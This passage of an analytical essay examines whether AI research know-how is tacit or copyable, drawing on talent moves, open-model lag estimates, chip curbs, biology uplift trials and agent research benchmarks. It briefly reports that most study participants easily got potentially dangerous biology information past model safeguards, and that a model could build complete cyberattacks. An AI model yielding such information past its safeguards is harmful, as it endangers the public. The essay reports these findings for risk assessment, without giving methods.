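Chips and experienced staff were not enough for xAI to overtake OpenAI in 2025 either. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took more than seven times as much compute as training OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out a month later. Grok 4 scored 147.4 on Epoch's index and GPT-5 scored 150. Epoch calls both compute estimates speculative, and the scores' margins of error overlap.

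These cases suggest that organisation matters. A laboratory has to choose between competing ideas, drop the ones that fail and get its data, training and chip specialists to work on the same plan. One recruit would struggle to bring this collective skill to another laboratory, which might explain why Anthropic's founders did so well after leaving as a group. But the evidence that organisation matters is mostly that other explanations seem insufficient. Meta might have fallen behind because good researchers left, or because it made a few unlucky technical choices.

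### Trade-secret suits

Employers have trouble stopping know-how from leaving with their staff. California, where most of the leading American laboratories are based, does not enforce noncompete clauses. A company there can sue someone for taking files or passing on secrets, but cannot stop an engineer from using general skill in a new job.

In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files before taking a job at OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI, accusing the company of hiring xAI's staff to get xAI's secrets. OpenAI denied this. In February 2026 a judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI, finding that it included too little about wrongdoing by OpenAI itself, but allowed xAI to revise it. Linwei Ding was convicted in a criminal case of taking Google's files, and according to Toner he was the first person convicted on AI-related charges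 under the Economic Espionage Act.

These cases concern files, because a company can much more easily prove that somebody copied a file than that somebody remembered a sentence. They therefore can't show how much know-how people have carried between laboratories in their heads.

Britain allows some noncompete clauses. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was paying some departing staff there not to work for a rival for up to a year. The arrangement makes sense if much of what these employees know goes out of date quickly. A year's delay would do less to protect a general skill, such as judging which experiments to scale up.

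### How far behind the followers are

Researchers usually measure a lead in AI as the time between two models reaching the same score. China's strongest models are mostly open-weight, so the lag of open-weight models is also a rough estimate of China's lag.

Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag by counting the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched its score to the release of the open model's weights. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337 on an index designed for comparisons over time, a level that a Claude model had reached 64 days before the release. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

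Epoch AI calculated how far open-weight models lagged behind closed models on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and got an average of four months. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up unless the closed model was significantly better. When it required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average rose to six months. Epoch had earlier found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

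The lag is often longer on particular skills. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts Zhipu's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in October. According to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute had put the best open models four to seven months behind on similar skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

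One reason for these differences is that developers can tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models* used nine public benchmarks and eight with private questions. Open models were about four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten on the private ones.

| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index, December 2026 | 93 days |
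| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, general index, December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, general index, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Semafor | Best open-weight models, cybersecurity, August 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months |
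| *How far behind are open models* | Open models, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

Differences in scores are harder to interpret than differences in dates. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that AI leads do not last, noting that the gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. But a gap in test scores shrinks anyway when both models approach full marks. A hard test can instead make a small lead look large. In July 2026 British and American government testers published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 scored 32.2 percent and the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. That gap could represent only a few months of progress.

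Tests also go out of date, so Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against using one set of benchmarks for every period. They say nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, despite the excitement about it, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. All these measures miss models that developers have finished but not released, so the real lead may be longer.

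Even so, the measured lags are short compared with those for fighter jets or advanced chips, and they cover every cause of delay, including missing know-how. Competitors to a withheld model can also appear soon. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, by Anthropic's researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks by itself. Anthropic had announced the first model able to do this, Claude Mythos Preview, five months earlier and had given only selected defenders access. Zhipu therefore probably had little chance to learn from that model's answers, though it did use other Claude models.

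### Chips as a rival explanation

Chinese laboratories are short of advanced chips, which could explain much of their remaining lag. On 19 November 2026 an American rule also began to restrict their use of such chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot expects its major releases to come a year or more apart, instead of six months, if it loses access to chips overseas entirely, according to unnamed people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

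Slower releases would increase Moonshot's average lag even if its researchers were as good as before. If the leaders improve steadily and Moonshot releases a model every T days, its average lag is:

average lag = lag at release + T/2

If Moonshot released a new model every six months, each with a lag of 64 days at release, it would be about five months behind on average. If it released one every year, it would be about eight months behind. The lag at release would probably grow too, because Moonshot would have less compute for each model.

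Chinese developers already seem to use their compute efficiently. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-5, and K2.5 scored 148.2 against GPT-5's 150. K2.5 came out almost six months later, but if better algorithms halve the compute needed every eight months, that delay would explain only about a 1.6-fold reduction. Moonshot may also have been unusually efficient or trained K2.5 on other models' answers, or the estimate for GPT-5, which is speculative, may be too high. The comparison gives no sign that Moonshot lacked the know-how to train models with little compute.

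Zhipu is also trying to make up for a lack of chips with better design. It says that GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, matches models with two to three trillion.

But laboratories also need chips to gain know-how. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on compute for the final training run of its V3 model, the basis for R1. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that this excluded earlier research and experiments, and that analysts put the company's total spending on servers at around $1.6 billion. A laboratory with fewer chips can run fewer experiments, so it learns less about which ideas work at full scale. After a few years, its shortage of chips could look like a lack of skill, as happened in Soviet chip factories that produced too little to learn from their mistakes.

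The new rule might have helped to separate the two, since it removes chips but not researchers. But American developers were tightening their defences against distillation at the same time. Zhipu had planned to release a larger model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 and missed the date. One of The Business Times' sources blamed those defences for part of the delay, and said the chip rule could push the release into 2027. If Moonshot's next major model is also late, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the company was short of chips or of Claude's answers to train on.

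## Whether AI turns human skill into something that can be copied

AI laboratories lose know-how when researchers leave and gain it when they hire. That could change as models take over some of the research, because anyone who has a model's file can copy it in hours. If a model can acquire a skill that people never managed to put into words, the skill becomes about as easy to copy as a document. The argument for this has three steps:

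1. A conventional program follows rules, so a programmer must first be able to state them. A neural network needs only examples of a task, and training adjusts its weights until it does the task in a similar way.
2. A network can therefore pick up a skill that nobody can explain, as long as people have left enough examples of it.
3. The skill is then in the weights, which people can copy exactly without meeting anyone who has the skill.

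Strong players of the board game Go often can't say why a move looks right. The AI company DeepMind trained a network on about 30 million positions from human games until it predicted the player's next move 57 percent of the time. DeepMind then improved the network by having versions of it play each other. In 2016 the resulting program, AlphaGo, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. A second copy of AlphaGo would have played as well as the first, without the years a human champion's pupil needs to approach the champion's level.

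Under MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition, AlphaGo's weights are explicit knowledge because people can store and copy them without personal contact, but nobody could learn Go by reading them. In bomb design and jet engines, skill that was hard to explain was usually hard to copy. A trained network's skill can be easy to copy even when it is impossible to explain, and it can still be used after the people who supplied the examples have retired. If the weapons laboratories had recorded enough of their designers' work to train a network, that would weaken the argument that nuclear weapons could be uninvented.

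This argument is limited because a network needs examples to learn from, and many manual skills leave almost no record. A network that imitates everyone's work equally will also learn typical practice, unless the training data show which attempts turned out well.

### Polanyi's paradox

In 2014 the economist David Autor gave the name "Polanyi's paradox" to the old problem that people can't program a computer to do what they can't explain. He used it to explain why computers had taken over bookkeeping and repetitive factory work but few jobs that needed judgement or common sense. Ten years earlier, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had given the example of a driver turning left across oncoming traffic, which seemed too complicated to reduce to rules.

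Autor knew that machine learning might offer a way round the paradox, but he thought its results were uneven. He suggested that software trained on pictures might never reliably recognise a chair, because a chair is defined by being made for sitting on. But models now recognise chairs easily and can discuss what they are for, and driverless taxis turn across traffic in several cities. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, take the newer view that machine learning systems can learn tasks that once required tacit knowledge gained through experience.

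Harry Collins had a different reason for thinking tacit knowledge would hold machines back. He argued in a 2018 book, *Artifictional Intelligence*, that computers would not become fluent in a human language unless they took part in human society. Language models then became fluent by training on text. In 2024 Collins called the improvement startling but maintained that learning from the internet differs from growing up among people. He used this difference to explain why models state falsehoods as fluently as facts.

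He is right that the two are different, but his original prediction was about fluency, and it was wrong. People's writing contains much of their collective knowledge, so a model can learn much of it second-hand. It learns less of what a community does without writing about it, or started doing after the model's training ended.

### Spreading the habits of the best workers

Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software company as it introduced an assistant built on one of OpenAI's GPT models. The assistant followed agents' chats with customers and suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore. The company introduced it gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting.

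Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents improved by about 30 percent. The most skilled agents got only slightly faster, and the quality of their conversations fell a little. Agents who used the assistant did as well after two months in the job as agents without it did after more than six.

The researchers infer that the assistant spread the practices of the best agents. After it arrived, less skilled agents began to write more like highly skilled ones. Agents also seem to have learned from it, because they stayed more productive than before during outages, when it made no suggestions. This effect was larger for those who had used the assistant longer and followed its suggestions more closely.

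Some of the gain probably came from the assistant improving the agents' English, especially outside the United States, which it could do without learning from the company's best agents. The researchers call the change in writing style only suggestive evidence. The agents' skill was also modest, since most people could acquire it in about half a year without help. Copying what a bomb designer learns in ten years of training would be a much harder test.

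In the same study, the best agents followed the assistant more and more, even though its suggestions made their work slightly worse. If they stop finding their own solutions, later models will have fewer good examples to learn from.

Models can also put a skill into words. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) compared advice that a model extracted from expert mathematics tutors' conversations with the tutors' own accounts of their methods. Novices who trained on the model's version scored higher, and significantly closer to the experts, than those who trained on the tutors' version. The tutors' skill was therefore partly what Collins calls relational knowledge, which people can write down. A model that can do this cheaply would remove one of the most common reasons manuals are incomplete.

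Companies have started to collect the necessary examples. *Tacit Knowledge Management with Generative AI* (2026) describes pilot projects to capture workplace know-how at leading Japanese companies. Meta was tracking employees' keystrokes on sites such as Google and LinkedIn for an AI training project, according to a CNBC report cited in *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026). The same paper cites research on whether awareness of AI leads employees to hide what they know. Employees have a reason to hide it if they expect the recordings to train their replacements.

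### Questions about laboratory work

Much of the skill in laboratory biology is manual and visual. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Jasper Götting and colleagues published in 2025, covers the part that can be tested with questions. It has 279 questions about laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects exactly the true ones. A random guess would be right one time in 16 with four statements and one time in 1,024 with ten.

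Virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 percent, better than 94 percent of them. Experts did no better on the 107 questions that need no image, scoring 21.1 percent according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

These results show that models had learned a lot of practical advice that most specialists did not have. But a question can only test knowledge that its author managed to write down, so the test leaves out the knowledge that would be hardest to copy. A high score can't show that a model has that knowledge.

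A good answer also helps only if the user can get it and use it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet. They also outscored experts without models on three of the four tests with expert scores. But the models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting the best answers the models could give.

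### Novices at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the research group Active Site tested this question in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. The group recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks without a teacher. Three of the tasks formed a core sequence that modelled producing a virus from its genetic code: growing human cells, assembling DNA and making a harmless virus. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

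| Result | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Experts' forecast for the core sequence | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Access to models made no detectable difference to the main result. The models did seem to help with growing cells. The group that had them succeeded about six days sooner, although the difference in success rates for all participants fell just short of statistical significance. The same group also got further through the work, with more people completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

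Models that beat virologists on written tests barely helped beginners in the lab, but this is weak evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge. Only nine people finished the core sequence, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Some of the difficulty also came from errors in explicit information rather than a lack of tacit skill. In the DNA task, for example, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials.

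More than half of the novices who had only the internet, without AI models, managed to grow cells. Biologists had expected this to be difficult for beginners, because people usually learn from a mentor how to keep a sample sterile and judge by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Video can show things that a written protocol can't describe, and it reaches millions of people who will never meet the demonstrator. Some tacit knowledge therefore spreads without personal contact even before anyone trains a model on it.

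The models in the trial are now well over a year old, and the participants were beginners at both biology and using the models. Those who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Two in five of the participants with access to models never uploaded an image, though a photograph would often have been the easiest way to show what had gone wrong.

### Whether missing skill protects against biological weapons

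The trial bears on an older dispute about whether a lack of tacit knowledge keeps people from making biological weapons. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel, who study the spread of weapons, argue that it is a serious obstacle. Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons* draws on interviews with former weapons scientists from the Soviet Union and the United States. She found that even large state programmes struggled to turn research into weapons, because skills were hard to transfer between sites and secrecy stopped specialists from learning from one another. Vogel studied a 2002 experiment in which American researchers recreated a virus from its published sequence, and found that the work relied on craft skill that specialists had built up over years.

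The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is a standard example for this side. It had money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks in the early 1990s are not known to have killed anyone, and its deadly 1995 attack on the Tokyo underground used a chemical weapon. But the biological attacks failed for several reasons. In one, the cult released a harmless strain of bacteria, and it may have lacked information or access to a dangerous strain as much as skill.

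Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey took the opposite side in a 2025 RAND paper, arguing that safety assessments of AI models underestimate the danger because they wrongly assume that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge. They pointed out that people without formal training have carried out complicated technical work from written instructions, as the Norwegian terrorist Anders Breivik did when he made explosives in 2011. They also judged that three models available in 2024 could accurately guide a user through a demanding task in virology. A more reassuring RAND study had found in 2024 that teams planning imaginary attacks with a model's help produced plans no more viable than those of teams with only the internet.

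Neither side's evidence fully supports its conclusion. Ouagrham-Gormley's and Vogel's cases predate language models, when a scientist who was stuck had to find a person to ask. Brent and McKelvey judged the accuracy of instructions that nobody followed in a laboratory, and success with explosives is weak evidence about work with living organisms. People who tried to follow written instructions and gave up are also much less likely to become famous than someone like Breivik.

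The Active Site trial gives some support to each. Accurate-looking instructions were not enough for most beginners, as Ouagrham-Gormley and Vogel would expect, but growing cells, supposedly a tacit skill, was fairly easy to learn. The trial left out several obstacles that a real attempt would face, such as getting materials and setting up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case, which seems right. A trained biologist would need less help from a model but might make much better use of it, because they could spot its mistakes and ask better questions.

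AI companies have not treated tacit knowledge as sufficient protection. Bengio and colleagues report that several of them added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The safeguards did not reliably block dangerous information at the time. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information from the models.

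### AI agents as AI researchers

AI research is a more favourable case for the argument, because nearly all of the work happens on computers, where it leaves a record that models can learn from. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how much of this work the company's own agents could do. (An agent is a model that can use software and carry out a task over many steps.) According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that agents completed these shares of the tasks that researchers gave them, without human help:

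| Task | Share completed unaided |
|---|---|
| Work that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, March 2026 | 23% |
| The same, October 2026 | 46% |
| Work that would take a person 4 to 8 hours, March 2026 | 13% |
| The same, October 2026 | 35% |
| Watching training runs for problems, August to October 2026 | 79% |
| Writing code to run finished models, August to October 2026 | 25% |

The 79 percent is especially relevant because noticing that a training run is going wrong is one of the skills laboratories have kept to themselves.

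OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise since March may not be due only to better agents. The median researcher said they would rather lose 40 percent of their team's staff than lose the agents. The question was hypothetical, but the answer suggests that people at OpenAI value the agents' work.

Judgement about experiments is harder to test than coding. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, built a benchmark for it out of eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test designs each experiment, a separate coding agent carries it out, and the model decides what to try next. Keeping the same coding agent for every model means that a model can't score well just by writing better code. Sherburn then compares how much compute a model and a human expert need to reach the same score:

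multiplier = compute the expert needs ÷ compute the model needs

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, so it needed about 43 percent of the expert's compute. On each problem, the model was compared with the best attempt by any of the 24 experts. The estimate is rough because there were so few problems. The true multiplier could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37, but the model would be ahead even at 1.15.

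This is the strongest evidence so far that models can acquire the judgement that seemed most likely to be tacit in AI research, but it covers only small experiments. Each attempt could use at most 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, while training DeepSeek's V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on similar chips. Deciding whether a result will hold at 70,000 times the scale is a different skill, with far fewer examples to learn from.

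Sherburn also gave the models their research problems, and choosing a good problem may be harder for them. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

Models also do worse when the experiments are biological. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested agents on 20 real decisions from the records of drug discovery and genomics laboratories. Agents received everything the laboratory had known at the time and had to decide what to do next. The best agent, running GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8 percent of the grading criteria, and Opus 5.5 met 40.5 percent. Agents interpreted the earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint often showed that they had the relevant knowledge. Collins would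 call this mismatched salience, since the agents had the information but did not see which part mattered. The scores may slightly understate the agents' ability, because the criteria came from what each laboratory decided, and another choice could sometimes have been as good.

### What a stolen model would now contain

If research skill moves into models, a thief who takes a model's weights gets that skill as well as a product. The thief could run as many copies at once as the available chips allowed and have them work on replacing the data, code and experimental records that the weights don't include.

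A simple calculation shows why this would not make human skill unnecessary. If agents do a share f of a laboratory's work instantly, and people do the rest at their usual speed, the work as a whole goes faster by a factor of:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f)

With f at 46 percent, the factor is about 1.85. The agents could not finish the remaining 54 percent of the work alone, so a group with no experienced researchers might get stuck on it. At f = 90 percent, the factor would be 10, and a shortage of skilled people would matter much less. OpenAI's percentages count only the tasks its researchers chose to hand over, so the share of all research would be different.

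Running the agents also takes compute. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. A rival that gave 500 researchers the median amount would need $1.2 million worth a day, before paying for any experiments. A stolen model would therefore replace some of the skill a rival lacks but increase its need for chips.

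Rivals don't have to steal most of this skill, because developers sell it. Anyone can pay to use Opus 5.5, and Alibaba used Claude to help build the systems in which Alibaba trains its own models. A rival would gain most from theft if the developer had a better research model that it was keeping for itself. Like any strong model, that model would have general skill at designing experiments, but it would contain the developer's particular recipes only if the developer had trained it on internal documents and code. Developers don't say whether they do that.

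### Skill that is not in the weights

Some practical knowledge has never been recorded in a form that a model could train on. For example, nobody could have written about the length of the TEA laser's electrical lead before somebody noticed that it mattered. Published records are also tidier than the work behind them. Partly for this reason, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of 100 routine tasks in November 2026. Existing tests mostly use charts and images that scientists selected for their papers, whereas everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations.

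Other skill is specific to one place. A chip factory has its own pipes, and an old microscope has its own faults, so a model trained elsewhere would have to learn about them on site. It could learn by running tests, as a new employee would, and could do so quickly where the equipment reports measurements automatically. A laboratory where people do everything by hand would first have to record much more of its work.

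Manual skill is the most obvious gap, since a language model can tell a beginner what healthy cells look like but can't do the pipetting. Robots may fill part of this gap. A robot wouldn't have to copy a technician's movements to get the same result, just as the machines that replaced "golden hands" in DNA copying didn't. Laboratories without such robots will still need someone who has practised.

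Using AI well has also become a skill. Novices in both biology studies got less out of the models than they could have, and four hours of training before the bench trial did not fix this. Experienced users divide work between several agents, check the results and learn which kinds of task tend to go wrong. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of OpenAI Codex users by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that more than 10 percent ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. This knowledge may not stay tacit for long. In the same study, 26.6 percent of users already relied on what OpenAI calls "skills", files of instructions for complex workflows that they could share with anyone.
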